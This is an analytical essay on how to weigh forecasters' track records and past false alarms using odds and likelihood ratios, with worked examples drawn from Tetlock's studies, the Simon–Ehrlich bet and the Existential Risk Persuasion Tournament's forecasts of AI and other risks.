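Suppose A also claims that more than twenty countries will have nuclear weapons by 2100. The effect of the missing test on that claim depends on how likely a test was if the claim is true and how likely if it is false. Even if the claim is true, this country might have had only a 50% chance of testing a weapon within ten years. If it is false, the chance might have been 30%. The lack of a test was then 50% likely if the claim is true and 70% likely if it is false, so the odds move only 1.4 to 1 against the claim. Someone who thought the claim 50% likely should now think it 42% likely.

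The miss counts more heavily against A's confidence. If A's 90% forecasts come true only 60% of the time, a miss had a 40% chance, compared with 10% if they come true 90% of the time. The miss therefore multiplies the odds that A is overconfident by four.

A's method is harder to judge, because a forecast usually depends on several steps. Tetlock and colleagues give the example of two imaginary forecasters in 1997 who both think North Korea has an 18% chance of becoming a nuclear power within ten years. One gives the government a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The other swaps those two numbers. North Korea's government survived and tested a weapon in 2006, so both forecasters get the same poor score. The government's survival shifts the odds by a factor of 4.5 towards the second forecaster, and the weapons test shifts them back by the same factor.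 To tell which forecaster understands North Korea's politics and which understands its weapons programme, we need their forecasts for each step.

### Updating on a person's reliability

A reader often has no rival forecaster to compare with and simply wants to know how far to trust someone's next confident claim. A standard way to work this out is to start with a guess about the person's reliability and treat it as though it came from earlier claims. Statisticians write such a guess as Beta(a, b), which means that the reader is as sure as if the person had already made *a* right claims and *b* wrong ones. The estimate after some real claims is

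(a + right claims) ÷ (a + b + all claims)

Suppose a reader expects 90% of a well-recommended commentator's confident claims to be right. The reader holds this view about as firmly as if she had been right on nine of ten earlier claims, which corresponds to a Beta(9, 1) prior. Then only two of her next five confident claims turn out right, and the estimate falls to (9 + 2) ÷ (10 + 5), or 73%. When she next says she is 90% sure of something, the reader should treat it as about 73% likely, unless there is other evidence.

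The 73% estimate is well above the 40% she scored because five claims are a small sample and the reader had some reason to trust her. The estimate also depends on how firm the reader's starting guess of 90% was. If that guess had carried as much weight as a hundred past claims, the estimate would fall only to 88%, but if it had carried as much weight as two, the estimate would fall to 54%. The reader should decide how firm the guess is before looking at the results, because afterward it is easy to choose the firmness that gives the answer they want. The 73% is also uncertain, since on these assumptions her true reliability could plausibly be between 49% and 92%.

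A poor record rarely justifies believing the opposite of what someone says. Suppose 5% of bold predictions of a certain kind come true, but 30% of one commentator's do. She is wrong more than twice as often as she is right, but her predicting an event should still raise your odds that it will happen from 1:19 to 3:7, a factor of about eight.

### When a date passes

Many forecasts of distant events come with a date. If the date passes without the event, the more probability the forecaster had placed on the event happening by then, the more our confidence in the underlying idea should fall. In practice, opponents tend to treat the whole idea as refuted, and supporters tend to say that nothing has changed.

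Suppose one view holds that a technology is on its way, and a rival view holds that it will not arrive this century. A date within the century then passes without the technology arriving, which the rival view had given a 100% chance. If the first view had given arrival by that date a 50% chance, the odds shift against it by a factor of 2. If it had given arrival a 95% chance, leaving 5% for no arrival, the odds shift by a factor of 20.

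| Chance given to arrival by the date | Odds move against the view by | Someone who believed it at 50% now believes it at | Someone who believed it at 80% now believes it at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 47% | 78% |
| 50% | 2 | 33% | 67% |
| 80% | 5 | 17% | 44% |
| 95% | 20 | 5% | 17% |
| 99% | 100 | 1% | 4% |

In 1965, Simon predicted human-level AI within twenty years but gave no probability. Its absence in 1985 was strong evidence against his view of AI if he meant 95%, but weak evidence if he meant 50%. His wording sounds closer to 95%. Its absence did not help decide between the people who thought human-level AI would take a century and those who thought it impossible, since neither group expected it by 1985.

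A forecaster whose date passes should usually name a later one, though this can look like cheating. Suppose she gave a technology a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, a 25% chance of arriving in the following ten years, and a 25% chance of arriving later or never. If 2026 ends without it, the two remaining probabilities double, so the chance of arrival by the end of 2036 becomes 50%. Her median date is now ten years later, although she has only updated her original probabilities to reflect that the technology did not arrive by 2026. The revision is unfair only if her new date is later than those probabilities implied and she cannot point to new evidence.

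But each time she postpones the date and another 50% deadline passes without the event, the odds move a further 2 to 1 against her view, so after three such deadlines they have moved 8 to 1. Most of this shift should happen gradually, before each deadline arrives. Someone who spreads a 50% chance evenly over ten years gives the event a chance of nearly 7% a year, so each year without it should lower the odds on her view by about 7%.

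### Several misses from one mistake

Multiplying the ratios for several forecasts is correct only if the forecasts are independent. Good states this condition explicitly for adding weights of evidence. People often break it without noticing, because a commentator's forecasts tend to rest on the same few beliefs.

Suppose A and B now forecast whether five things will happen in a small country's economy, such as exports rising or a foreign firm building a factory. All five depend on whether the government signs a trade deal. A gives the deal a 90% chance and B gives it 40%. They agree that each event has a 95% chance if the government signs and a 5% chance if it does not. The government does not sign, and none of the five events happens.

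A's chance of a miss on any one event was 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14%. B's was 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 95% = 59%. One miss therefore multiplies the odds in favour of B by 4.2. The effect of several misses depends on how likely each analyst thought it was that all the events would fail together. Multiplying by 4.2 again for each further miss would wrongly suggest that A has been thoroughly discredited.

| Misses | Odds towards B if the auditor treats them as independent | Correct odds towards B |
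|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 18 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 75 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 1,329 | 6.0 |

Five misses count for little more than one. They show only that there was no deal, and A and B disagreed about the deal by a factor of 6, so the misses can never move the odds beyond 6 to 1. Five hits would have overlapped just as much.

Statisticians can avoid the problem by letting forecasters update as they go. In the statistician Philip Dawid's "prequential" approach (short for "predictive sequential"), each forecast takes account of all the results so far. According to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, the approach's central condition is that the future is never used to predict the past. After the first miss, A would realise that the deal had probably fallen through and cut the chance of the second event from 86% to 34%. B would cut it from 41% to 8%. The second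 miss would then move the odds by a factor of only 92 ÷ 66, or about 1.4, and adding up the log scores would give the right total without any correction. Most public commentators make all their forecasts at once, so the auditor has to look for the shared assumption.

The same correction applies to a person's reliability. If the well-recommended commentator's three misses all came from one bad assumption, it is fairer to count them as one, which gives her two right out of three and raises the estimate from 73% to 85%. An auditor of Zitron would want to know how many of his misses come from the belief that AI is a bubble. Even if they all did, that would not excuse his certainty, because assumptions held with 99% confidence should turn out false only one time in a hundred.

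Large groups of forecasters can hide the same problem. In the 1997 part of Tetlock's long-range study, forecasters who thought nuclear deterrence was robust scored better on nuclear war than those who thought it fragile. The correlation was about 0.5 across 34 people, but all 34 were forecasting the same event, the use of a nuclear weapon in combat, which did not happen. The result is one observation, and the forecasters had on average thought non-use more likely. It is therefore very weak evidence about whether deterrence is fragile.

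### Excuses after a miss

People usually move less than the odds rule requires. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of her own view, which gives an event a 90% chance, while a rival view gives it 40%. If the event does not happen, her confidence in her view should fall from 80% to 40%. At the average rates Tetlock measured (59% of the required distance for foxes, 19% for hedgehogs), a fox would end up at about 56% and a hedgehog at about 72%. According to Collins, hedgehogs in some of the exercises moved the wrong way and became more confident.

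In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock catalogued the reasons experts gave for not changing their minds after a wrong forecast. They said the event had nearly happened, only the timing was off, or an outside shock had upset a sound forecast. Some said they had made the right mistake, because it was better to be safe than sorry. Tetlock tried adjusting the scores to allow for these excuses, and the hedgehogs still scored worse than the foxes. Many experts also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they had actually given, so they saw no error to explain.

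Any of these excuses can be true. An excuse is more likely to be fair if the forecaster warned beforehand that the problem could spoil the forecast, and if she would accept the same excuse when it counted against one of her successes or in favour of a rival. Collins notes that experts often excused their own wrong forecasts as near misses, but almost nobody suggested forgiving other people's.

In 1995 Quebec voted against independence by 50.6% to 49.4%. Someone who had given independence a 60% chance could reasonably say that her forecast was better than it looks, because independence nearly won. The vote share is separate evidence, and it counts in her favour if she expected a close vote and her rival expected a landslide. But then she must also accept that a forecaster who predicted a narrow defeat was lucky.

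Tetlock and colleagues applied the idea evenly in the study of nuclear weapons and borders. They asked how plausible it was that countries without the bomb could have got it, and that India, Pakistan and North Korea could have failed to. They counted only alternatives with a plausibility of roughly 25% or more, and Iran getting the bomb was the only one that qualified. They also rescored the border forecasts as if Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had each become independent. Everyone's scores got slightly worse, and specialists were still no better than generalists.

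**"Only the timing was off"** is a fair defence if the forecaster had left substantial probability for later dates, and the table of passed dates shows how much the miss should still count against her. If she gave 95% to a crash by 2025, she left only 5% for a later crash or none, so she cannot now claim that she always thought 2027 quite likely. If she would have taken credit for the date had the crash come on time, she has to take the blame for missing it.

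**An outside shock upset the forecast.** In 2019 many people would have forecast more airline passengers in 2020 than the year before. The pandemic made them wrong, but the error is weak evidence of how well they understood airlines. If a forecaster wrote "unless there is a war or a pandemic" and one happened, an auditor should count the forecast as neither a hit nor a miss. Without that condition, the forecast had to allow for shocks. If ten independent shocks could each ruin a forecast, and each has a 2% chance of happening in a given year, the chance of at least one is about 18%, so the forecaster should not be 95% sure. A forecaster who excuses a miss because of a war should also not claim a hit that a war brought about.

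Sometimes an existing result is enough to test an excuse for a wrong forecast. The border specialists in the long-range study could blame their poor forecasts on having to answer in a hurry, but the nuclear specialists were just as hurried and did well.

In an excerpt from his book on the Barnes & Noble site, Tetlock notes that people used similar defences in the debate over the Iraq war, and he blames such deadlocks on "each side's insistence on scoring its own performance". Tetlock and colleagues propose that rivals agree on the likelihood ratios before they see the results. For example, people who doubt that long-range forecasting is possible might put the chance that a study will find specialists have a sizeable advantage more than 25 years ahead at 10%, while their opponents put it at 50%. If the study finds that advantage, the odds move 5 to 1 towards the opponents. If it doesn't, they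 move 1.8 to 1 towards the doubters. Independent reviewers would then mark both sides on how strongly they resist unwelcome results and whether their excuses lead to new testable predictions. Tetlock and colleagues admit that reviewers would still sometimes disagree, but someone who breaks an agreed bet without offering a testable reason would be easy to spot.

### Dropping a sound method too soon

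A wrong forecast can also move you too far. Suppose A's method is sound, and events to which it gives 90% happen 90% of the time, while B gives the same events 40%. Nine times out of ten, the odds shift towards A by a factor of 2.25. One time in ten, they shift towards B by a factor of 6, even though B is wrong, and A then needs three hits to make up for the miss. A reader who gives up on A at the first miss will eventually give up on every good forecaster, because only forecasters who never commit themselves avoid such misses.

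Turing showed that evidence favours the truth on average, but that it varies a great deal around that average. If the evidence is expected to add up to 20 to 1 in favour of the better method, there is still an 11% chance that it will favour the worse one. Good recalls that the variation was disconcertingly large in the wartime codebreaking.

The longer a method has worked, the less one wrong forecast should change your confidence in it. A method that was right 90 times out of 100 and then fails once has an estimated reliability of 89%. One that was right nine times out of ten and then fails once drops to 82%. Neither failure would justify abandoning the method. Anyone who judged base rates only by the intelligence tournament's question about a fatal clash at sea would have rejected a method that worked well on the other questions.

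When you abandon a method, the most tempting one to adopt is that of someone who got the surprising event right, who may only have been lucky. Suppose one of 1,000 commentators can really foresee market crashes and is right 90% of the time, while each of the others has a 1% chance of calling the next crash by luck. After the crash, about ten lucky commentators will be able to say they predicted it, so a commentator who called it has only about an 8% chance of being the real expert.

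The *Hurdles* essay makes a similar point about forecasting. It accepts that updating on evidence fails when nobody has thought of the right hypothesis, but argues that this is a poor reason to switch to something like scenario planning, since scenarios can assume even more about the shape of the future. One of Tetlock's experiments gives some support to this. He asked experts about the break-up of Canada, first as a simple question and then as a set of detailed scenarios. Their probabilities added up to 100% for the simple question, as they should, but to 158% on average for the scenarios, and to 209% for the foxes. When the foxes adjusted their numbers to add up to 100% again, their forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs'.

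## What past false alarms say about a new warning

When someone warns of a new disaster, sceptics often cite other forecasters' failed warnings as evidence against the new one. The usual example is the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrongly predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now" (quoted in Hektoen International, a journal of medicine and the humanities).

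Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026) uses Ehrlich's failed forecasts to argue that species loss today is much less serious than he claimed. It also cites a study that found extinctions peaked about a century ago and have since declined. That study is direct evidence about species, and Ehrlich's mistake about famine adds little to it.

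### The argument as a base rate

Ehrlich's errors are mainly evidence about his own reliability. To cast doubt on other people's warnings, a sceptic needs a reference class of similar past warnings. Ben Landau-Taylor assembles one in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026). Since the First World War, he writes, many people have believed that industrial technology was about to destroy civilisation. Between the wars they feared that weapons in general were becoming too destructive. Later they feared fallout covering the planet, nuclear winter (smoke from burning cities blocking out the sun), overpopulation, the exhaustion of raw materials, pollution, and a planet too hot to live on, and many now fear AI.

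Landau-Taylor thinks these fears follow a common pattern. Intellectuals point out, usually correctly, that something would end civilisation if it went far enough. Some then argue, on weaker grounds, that this will happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story and drop the caveats. After twenty or thirty years most people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the argument.

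Seven fears came before AI, and none has come true. Laplace's rule of succession gives the eighth a chance of

(0 + 1) ÷ (7 + 2) = 11%

This estimate is probably too high, because the rule starts from even odds, and few people would give the end of civilisation even odds to begin with. But the count of failed warnings alone cannot make the chance tiny, because the rule's answer falls below 1% only after about a hundred of them. A sceptic could reach a hundred by including scares about things like video games, but those are much less similar to the warning in question.

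The seven are not all clear failures either. The nuclear winter prediction is untested because there has been no large nuclear war. Landau-Taylor doubts it because smoke from the Gulf War's oil fires in 1991 and Canadian wildfires in 2017 did not rise or linger as the models predicted. Between the wars, the minority who named the bombing of cities as the particular danger were right that bombers would destroy cities, but wrong that civilisation would not survive. Landau-Taylor does not use the base rate to dismiss new warnings. He says people should judge each one on its technical merits and insist on a complete argument, however eminent its supporters.

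People who give a new warning often say that this time is different. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer objects that everyone who predicted the end times thought they were the exception. He is right that saying so proves nothing, but it doesn't count against them either, because people whose warnings came true also thought they had better reasons than earlier alarmists.

### Why one false alarm proves so little

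Many sceptics cite one past false alarm instead of a base rate. In a 2024 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander discusses the argument that AI will be fine because people once feared coffee and coffee turned out to be fine. He compares it to arguing that AI must be a fish because somebody was once wrong to deny that halibut are fish.

Alexander looks for a sensible version of the argument. If the example shows just that warnings can be wrong, it refutes only people who are certain of disaster, and there are few of those. The speaker may instead want to remind us of many other false alarms. But people have also ignored real dangers, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. The reminder helps only if false alarms are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has shown this.

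The example could also be one small piece of evidence among many, in which case its value depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose one theory is that 90% of warnings are false and another is that 50% are. If a warning picked at random turns out to be false, the odds shift towards the first theory by a factor of 1.8 (90 ÷ 50). But someone who goes looking for a false alarm will find one whichever theory is true, so their example doesn't shift the odds.

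Alexander admits that people on his own side argue the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford called nuclear chain reactions impossible less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had liked this as a warning against ruling out superintelligent AI, but one mistaken sceptic is no better evidence than one mistaken alarmist. Coffee is also a poor example of a false alarm, because rulers feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people did organise there before the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

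### What quiet years show

Warnings also differ in confidence, and this matters a great deal when the disaster doesn't happen. Suppose one person puts the risk of a disaster at 0.5% a year, another at 5% a year, and a third at 90% within ten years. A reader considers the three estimates equally likely to be right. Ten years then pass without the disaster.

| View | Chance it gave to ten quiet years | Reader's probability before | Reader's probability after |
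|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a year | 95% | 33% | 58% |
| 5% a year | 60% | 33% | 36% |
| 90% within ten years | 10% | 33% | 6% |

The quiet decade is only about 1.6 times as likely under the 0.5% view as under the 5% view (95 ÷ 60). It is strong evidence against the third person's view, since it is about 6 times as likely under the 5% view and 9.5 times as likely under the 0.5% view. The 5% view becomes slightly more credible because the third view loses so much credibility. It would take about 65 quiet years to favour 0.5% a year over 5% by 20 to 1, and nearly 750 to favour 0.1% over 0.5% by the same odds.

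A sceptic with a list of failed warnings needs to find out how likely the people who gave them thought the disasters were. Suppose ten people warned of ten unrelated disasters and each gave theirs a 5% chance. If all ten were right about the risk, there was still about a 60% chance that none of the disasters would happen. If each had correctly said 90%, that chance would have been one in ten billion.

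Ehrlich forecast famine with near certainty, so the failure of that forecast counts heavily against his view. He also once said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. Taken literally, that gave England a 50% chance of surviving, so its survival shifts the odds against his view by only about 2 to 1, even though the claim sounds wilder than the famine forecast.

A forecast with many caveats can still be checked if it gives a median date. Landau-Taylor complains that careful writers attach so many caveats that nobody can ever prove them wrong, and mentions *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI threatens humanity. After criticism, its writers added a note explaining that 2027 was only their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their medians ranged from 2028 to 2032. If 2032 ends without human-level AI, the odds will move 2 to 1 against anyone whose median was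 2032, compared with someone who expected it much later. The complaint is fairer when a warning has no date and no probability. Edgy Optimist's *False Prophets of Doom* recalls the old advice never to give a date for the end of the world. Following that advice protects forecasters from being proved wrong, but it leaves readers with no forecast to score.

### Which warnings people count

The base rate of disaster warnings coming true depends on what counts as a disaster. If we count only warnings that civilisation will end, the rate has to be zero because we are still here, just as every past date predicted for human-level AI has to be wrong until it arrives. Alexander points out that many of the usual examples, such as overpopulation, were never about everyone dying. Prophecies of mass death have sometimes come true, and he lists the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS, so a sceptic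 who counts such warnings will get a rate above zero.

Landau-Taylor's class also includes only fears that became popular, leaving out those that stayed with specialists, such as engineered pandemics and runaway nanotechnology. If he is right that fears spread because they make good stories, the failure of popular fears to come true is good evidence about other popular fears, but weaker evidence about a warning that a few specialists have worked out in detail and the public has ignored.

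### Warnings that people acted on

Sometimes people prevent a disaster by heeding a warning. In 1974 the chemist Sherwood Rowland, who had helped discover that chemicals in aerosol sprays could destroy the ozone layer, told his wife that his work was going well but probably meant the end of the world. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the chemicals. Counting his warning as a false alarm would be a mistake.

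Ehrlich cannot argue that his warnings prevented the famines he forecast. In Human Progress' *Predictions of the End of the World, Redux* (2025), the philosopher Maarten Boudry concludes that the environmental warnings of the 1970s did not prevent the disasters they described. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, recommended that the world stop the growth of its population and economy, but both kept growing. India and China did adopt harsh birth-control policies, but countries without such policies also escaped the forecast famines. Boudry credits better crop varieties, fertiliser and irrigation. Ehrlich himself had also said in advance that no crash programme would prevent the famine.

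Boudry's comparison is a good general test, because if the warning was right, places that ignored it should have suffered. He also accepts that food shortages and pollution were real problems that would have got worse without action. Governments banned lead in petrol, and factories fitted filters to their chimneys. Landau-Taylor, who puts pollution on his list of failed apocalypses, notes that most wealthy countries made such improvements compulsory in the 1970s.

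Suppose that seven of ten old warnings were baseless and that people prevented the other three disasters. None of the ten disasters happened, so the base rate is zero, but three in ten would have happened if nobody had acted. Someone who argues that we can safely ignore a new warning needs the second rate, and cannot get it by counting disasters that occurred.

### Disasters that would leave nobody to count them

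If a disaster had killed everyone, there would be nobody to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the past therefore makes such disasters look rarer than they are. In their example, there was a 50% chance of a gigantic volcanic eruption during a certain period of human evolution, and humans had a 10% chance of surviving one. Given that we exist, the chance that the eruption happened is

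(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 9%

In one example in "Anthropic Shadow", the true probability of a catastrophe is 5.5 times higher than the estimate from history. This ratio grows without limit as the chance of surviving the catastrophe falls toward zero, so the paper concludes that we should have no confidence in estimates from history for events that would certainly kill everyone. If it is right, we can't learn anything about the risk of human extinction from years without a catastrophe.

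The effect is small for disasters that humanity would probably survive. If the chance of survival is 90% instead of 10%, the same formula gives a factor of only 1.06. Famine and pollution leave many survivors, so people who wrongly predicted them can't use this argument as a defense.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the problem disappears even for extinction. The volcano example assumes that we already know the true probability, but people study the past to learn it, and our survival is part of the evidence. Suppose the chance of an eruption was either 50% or 5%, people again had a 10% chance of surviving one, and geologists find that none happened.

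| | If the chance was 50% | If the chance was 5% | Odds towards 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans survive | 55% | 95.5% | 1.74 |
| No eruption, given that humans survive | 90.9% | 99.5% | 1.09 |
| Both | 50% | 95% | 1.90 |

Ćirković and colleagues are right about the second row, since a quiet past is almost equally likely under both possibilities once we assume that we survived. But survival is more likely if the risk is lower, and multiplying the two factors gives 1.9. Thomas imagines a Martian who watches the Earth and is in no danger herself. She would also get 1.9, by dividing 95% by 50%.

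Thomas gives another example of why survival counts as evidence. A researcher who seeks out people aged 100 learns nothing about their diet from the fact that none of them has died of a heart attack. If she had picked them at random when they were young and they had all reached 100, she would have learned a lot. Neither case is exactly like ours, but the calculation treats our survival as evidence, as in the second. Thomas's argument is convincing, so quiet years count in the usual way, though they are still only weak evidence about small risks.

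### The Simon–Ehrlich wager

Ehrlich made one forecast with exact terms, and people still argue about what it showed. The economist Julian Simon believed that resources become cheaper in the long run as population grows, because people respond to shortages by using less, finding new supplies, inventing substitutes and recycling. In 1980 he challenged Ehrlich to choose any raw materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte, chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, over ten years. If the inflation-adjusted price of this $1,000 basket rose, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it fell, they would pay him.

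All five metals became cheaper after inflation, so Ehrlich lost the bet and sent Simon a cheque for $576.07 in October 1990. *Luck or insight* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020) reports that the basket's real price had fallen by 36%. In *Truth Serum*, published on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that because both sides of a bet agree beforehand on what counts, the loser cannot later claim to have really won.

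Whether Simon would usually have won is less clear. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, replayed the bet for every starting year since 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of the time. The real bet ran during one of the 15 worst ten-year periods for him. Pooley and Tupy measured the metals' prices in hours of manual work instead of adjusting them for inflation, and found that Simon would have won a small majority of the bets. They also tried leaving out war years, because the original contract was void if the United States was at war when the contract ended.

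| Analysis | Measure | Periods | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Price after inflation | 99 of ten years | Ehrlich in 61.6% |
| Kiel and colleagues | Price after inflation | 84 of 25 years | Ehrlich in 59.5% |
| Pooley and Tupy | Hours of work | 110 of ten years | Simon in 54.2% |
| Pooley and Tupy | Hours of work, without war years | 73 of ten years | Simon in 69.9% |

The two measures can give different results because wages have risen faster than prices in general, so a metal can become more expensive compared with other goods and still take fewer hours to earn. The winner can also depend on the starting year. In Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010), Simon wins eight of the ten bets that start in the 1980s but only four of those that start in the 1990s. The percentages are also less reliable than they look because the periods overlap. Only ten separate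 ten-year periods fit between 1900 and 2008, and six wins out of ten would not be surprising if each man had an even chance.

Ehrlich may also have chosen his metals badly. *Better lucky than good* (2022) treats the bet as an investment and concludes that a careful choice of metals and amounts would have given him a better than even chance of winning. Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, objects more fundamentally that prices show how scarce resources are relative to one another, not whether all of them are running out.

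In Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), the law professor James Salzman, a friend of Ehrlich's, recalls Ehrlich admitting that he had not understood how powerfully markets push down commodity prices. Salzman thinks Ehrlich was still right about what mattered most, because clean air, a stable climate and the variety of species have no market price, and the bet on metals did not test them.

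Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider later offered Simon a bet that 15 trends would get worse between 1994 and 2004, including global temperature and the number of surviving species. Simon refused, saying that this was like betting on the state of the running track instead of the athletes' performances. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again*, found that Simon would have lost on most of the measurable trends. But Simon also expected some of them. He thought, for example, that farmland per person would shrink because farms were becoming more productive, so a win for Ehrlich on that trend would not have helped decide between their views.

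In another bet from the same period, the sceptic lost. Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, describes how the climate scientist James Hansen won $100 from a sceptic named Ellsaesser when 1990 was the hottest year on record by all three measures used. Ellsaesser said Hansen had "lucked out" and did not change his mind. Anyone who uses the metals bet to dismiss environmental warnings should count Hansen's bet as well.

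## Whether accuracy on near questions carries over to distant ones

Most forecasts in anyone's record looked only a few months or years ahead, because those are the ones we can check. Using the record to judge a claim about 2100 assumes that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was designed partly to test this. The same people made forecasts for the next few years and for the rest of the century, so that the organisers could later compare the two.

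### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and most of the others were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate. Everyone first forecast alone. Teams of superforecasters and separate teams of experts then discussed the questions and revised their answers. The organisers merged the two kinds of team for another round of debate, after which each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise its own again. Participants wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts, and those whose comments teammates found most useful won cash prizes.

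Everyone had to forecast the chance of catastrophe and of human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. Participants also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-range questions. These are the median forecasts for 2100:

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
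|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The two groups agreed about natural causes, where both could start from a base rate, but disagreed about things that have never happened. Karger, interviewed by Rodriguez and Harris, takes the agreement as a sign that experts do not simply exaggerate every small risk.

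Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, used the forecasts of biological catastrophe to ask whether faster science is worth its dangers. His results depended heavily on whether he used the experts' forecasts or the superforecasters'.

Neither group was a random sample. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement whose members often worry about human extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some selection worked the other way. Karger recalls three superforecasters who refused to take part because they thought the risks were not serious.

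### How little the debate changed

The experts' median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3% during the tournament, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times at the start. Karger puts little weight on even this change because other events at the time could have moved the experts. Experts also dropped out more often, at a rate of 51% compared with 19% for superforecasters, according to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

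Some participants blamed the format. They debated in written comments, often waited more than a week for a reply, and hardly knew their teammates. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account appears in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought the organisers had spread the debate over too many questions. He would rather have argued about a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

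The organisers suggest another explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). People may look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little danger of an embarrassing result. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were. If this explanation is right, a forecaster may be disciplined about questions that will soon be scored but much less so about those that won't be scored in her lifetime. Her good short-range record would then be a poor guide to her distant forecasts.

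### What the first 38 results showed

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

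Individual forecasters did not beat the rules "nothing changes" and "the trend continues". Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat "nothing changes", but it did not beat "the trend continues".

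The superforecasters and the experts both overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

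Both groups underestimated AI, and the experts did better here. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
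| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but multiplying is valid only if the results were independent. They were not, because all four depended on how fast AI models were improving. The five forecasts above that rested on one trade deal had the same problem.

A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that AI progress could be either fast or slow, and that each of the four results had an 80% chance if it was fast and a 5% chance if it was slow. The experts gave the results an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. To arrive at those averages, the experts must have given fast progress a chance of about 26%, and the superforecasters about 6%. The probability of all four results together is then

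experts: 0.26 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 10.7%

superforecasters: 0.06 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 2.6%

The slow case adds almost nothing. The ratio is about 4 to 1, little more than the largest ratio for a single question. The 80% and 5% are invented, but any model in which one cause drives all four results will give a ratio far below 65.

Even 4 to 1 makes the experts look better than they were, because it leaves out the questions on hydrogen and carbon capture, where they were further from the truth than the superforecasters. The specialists expected faster progress than the generalists did in both AI and green technology, but they were right only about AI. People may choose a field because they expect a lot from it, so a specialist's optimism about it is not strong evidence on its own.

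The ratio also favours the experts' view of how fast AI would improve, but the disagreement about extinction is mostly about something else. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports a follow-up survey in which participants assumed that AI able to replace human labour, or to transform the economy as much, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Even on that assumption, the superforecasters' estimate was a sixth of the experts'.

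### What the lack of a correlation means

The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not clearly more worried or less worried than the least accurate.

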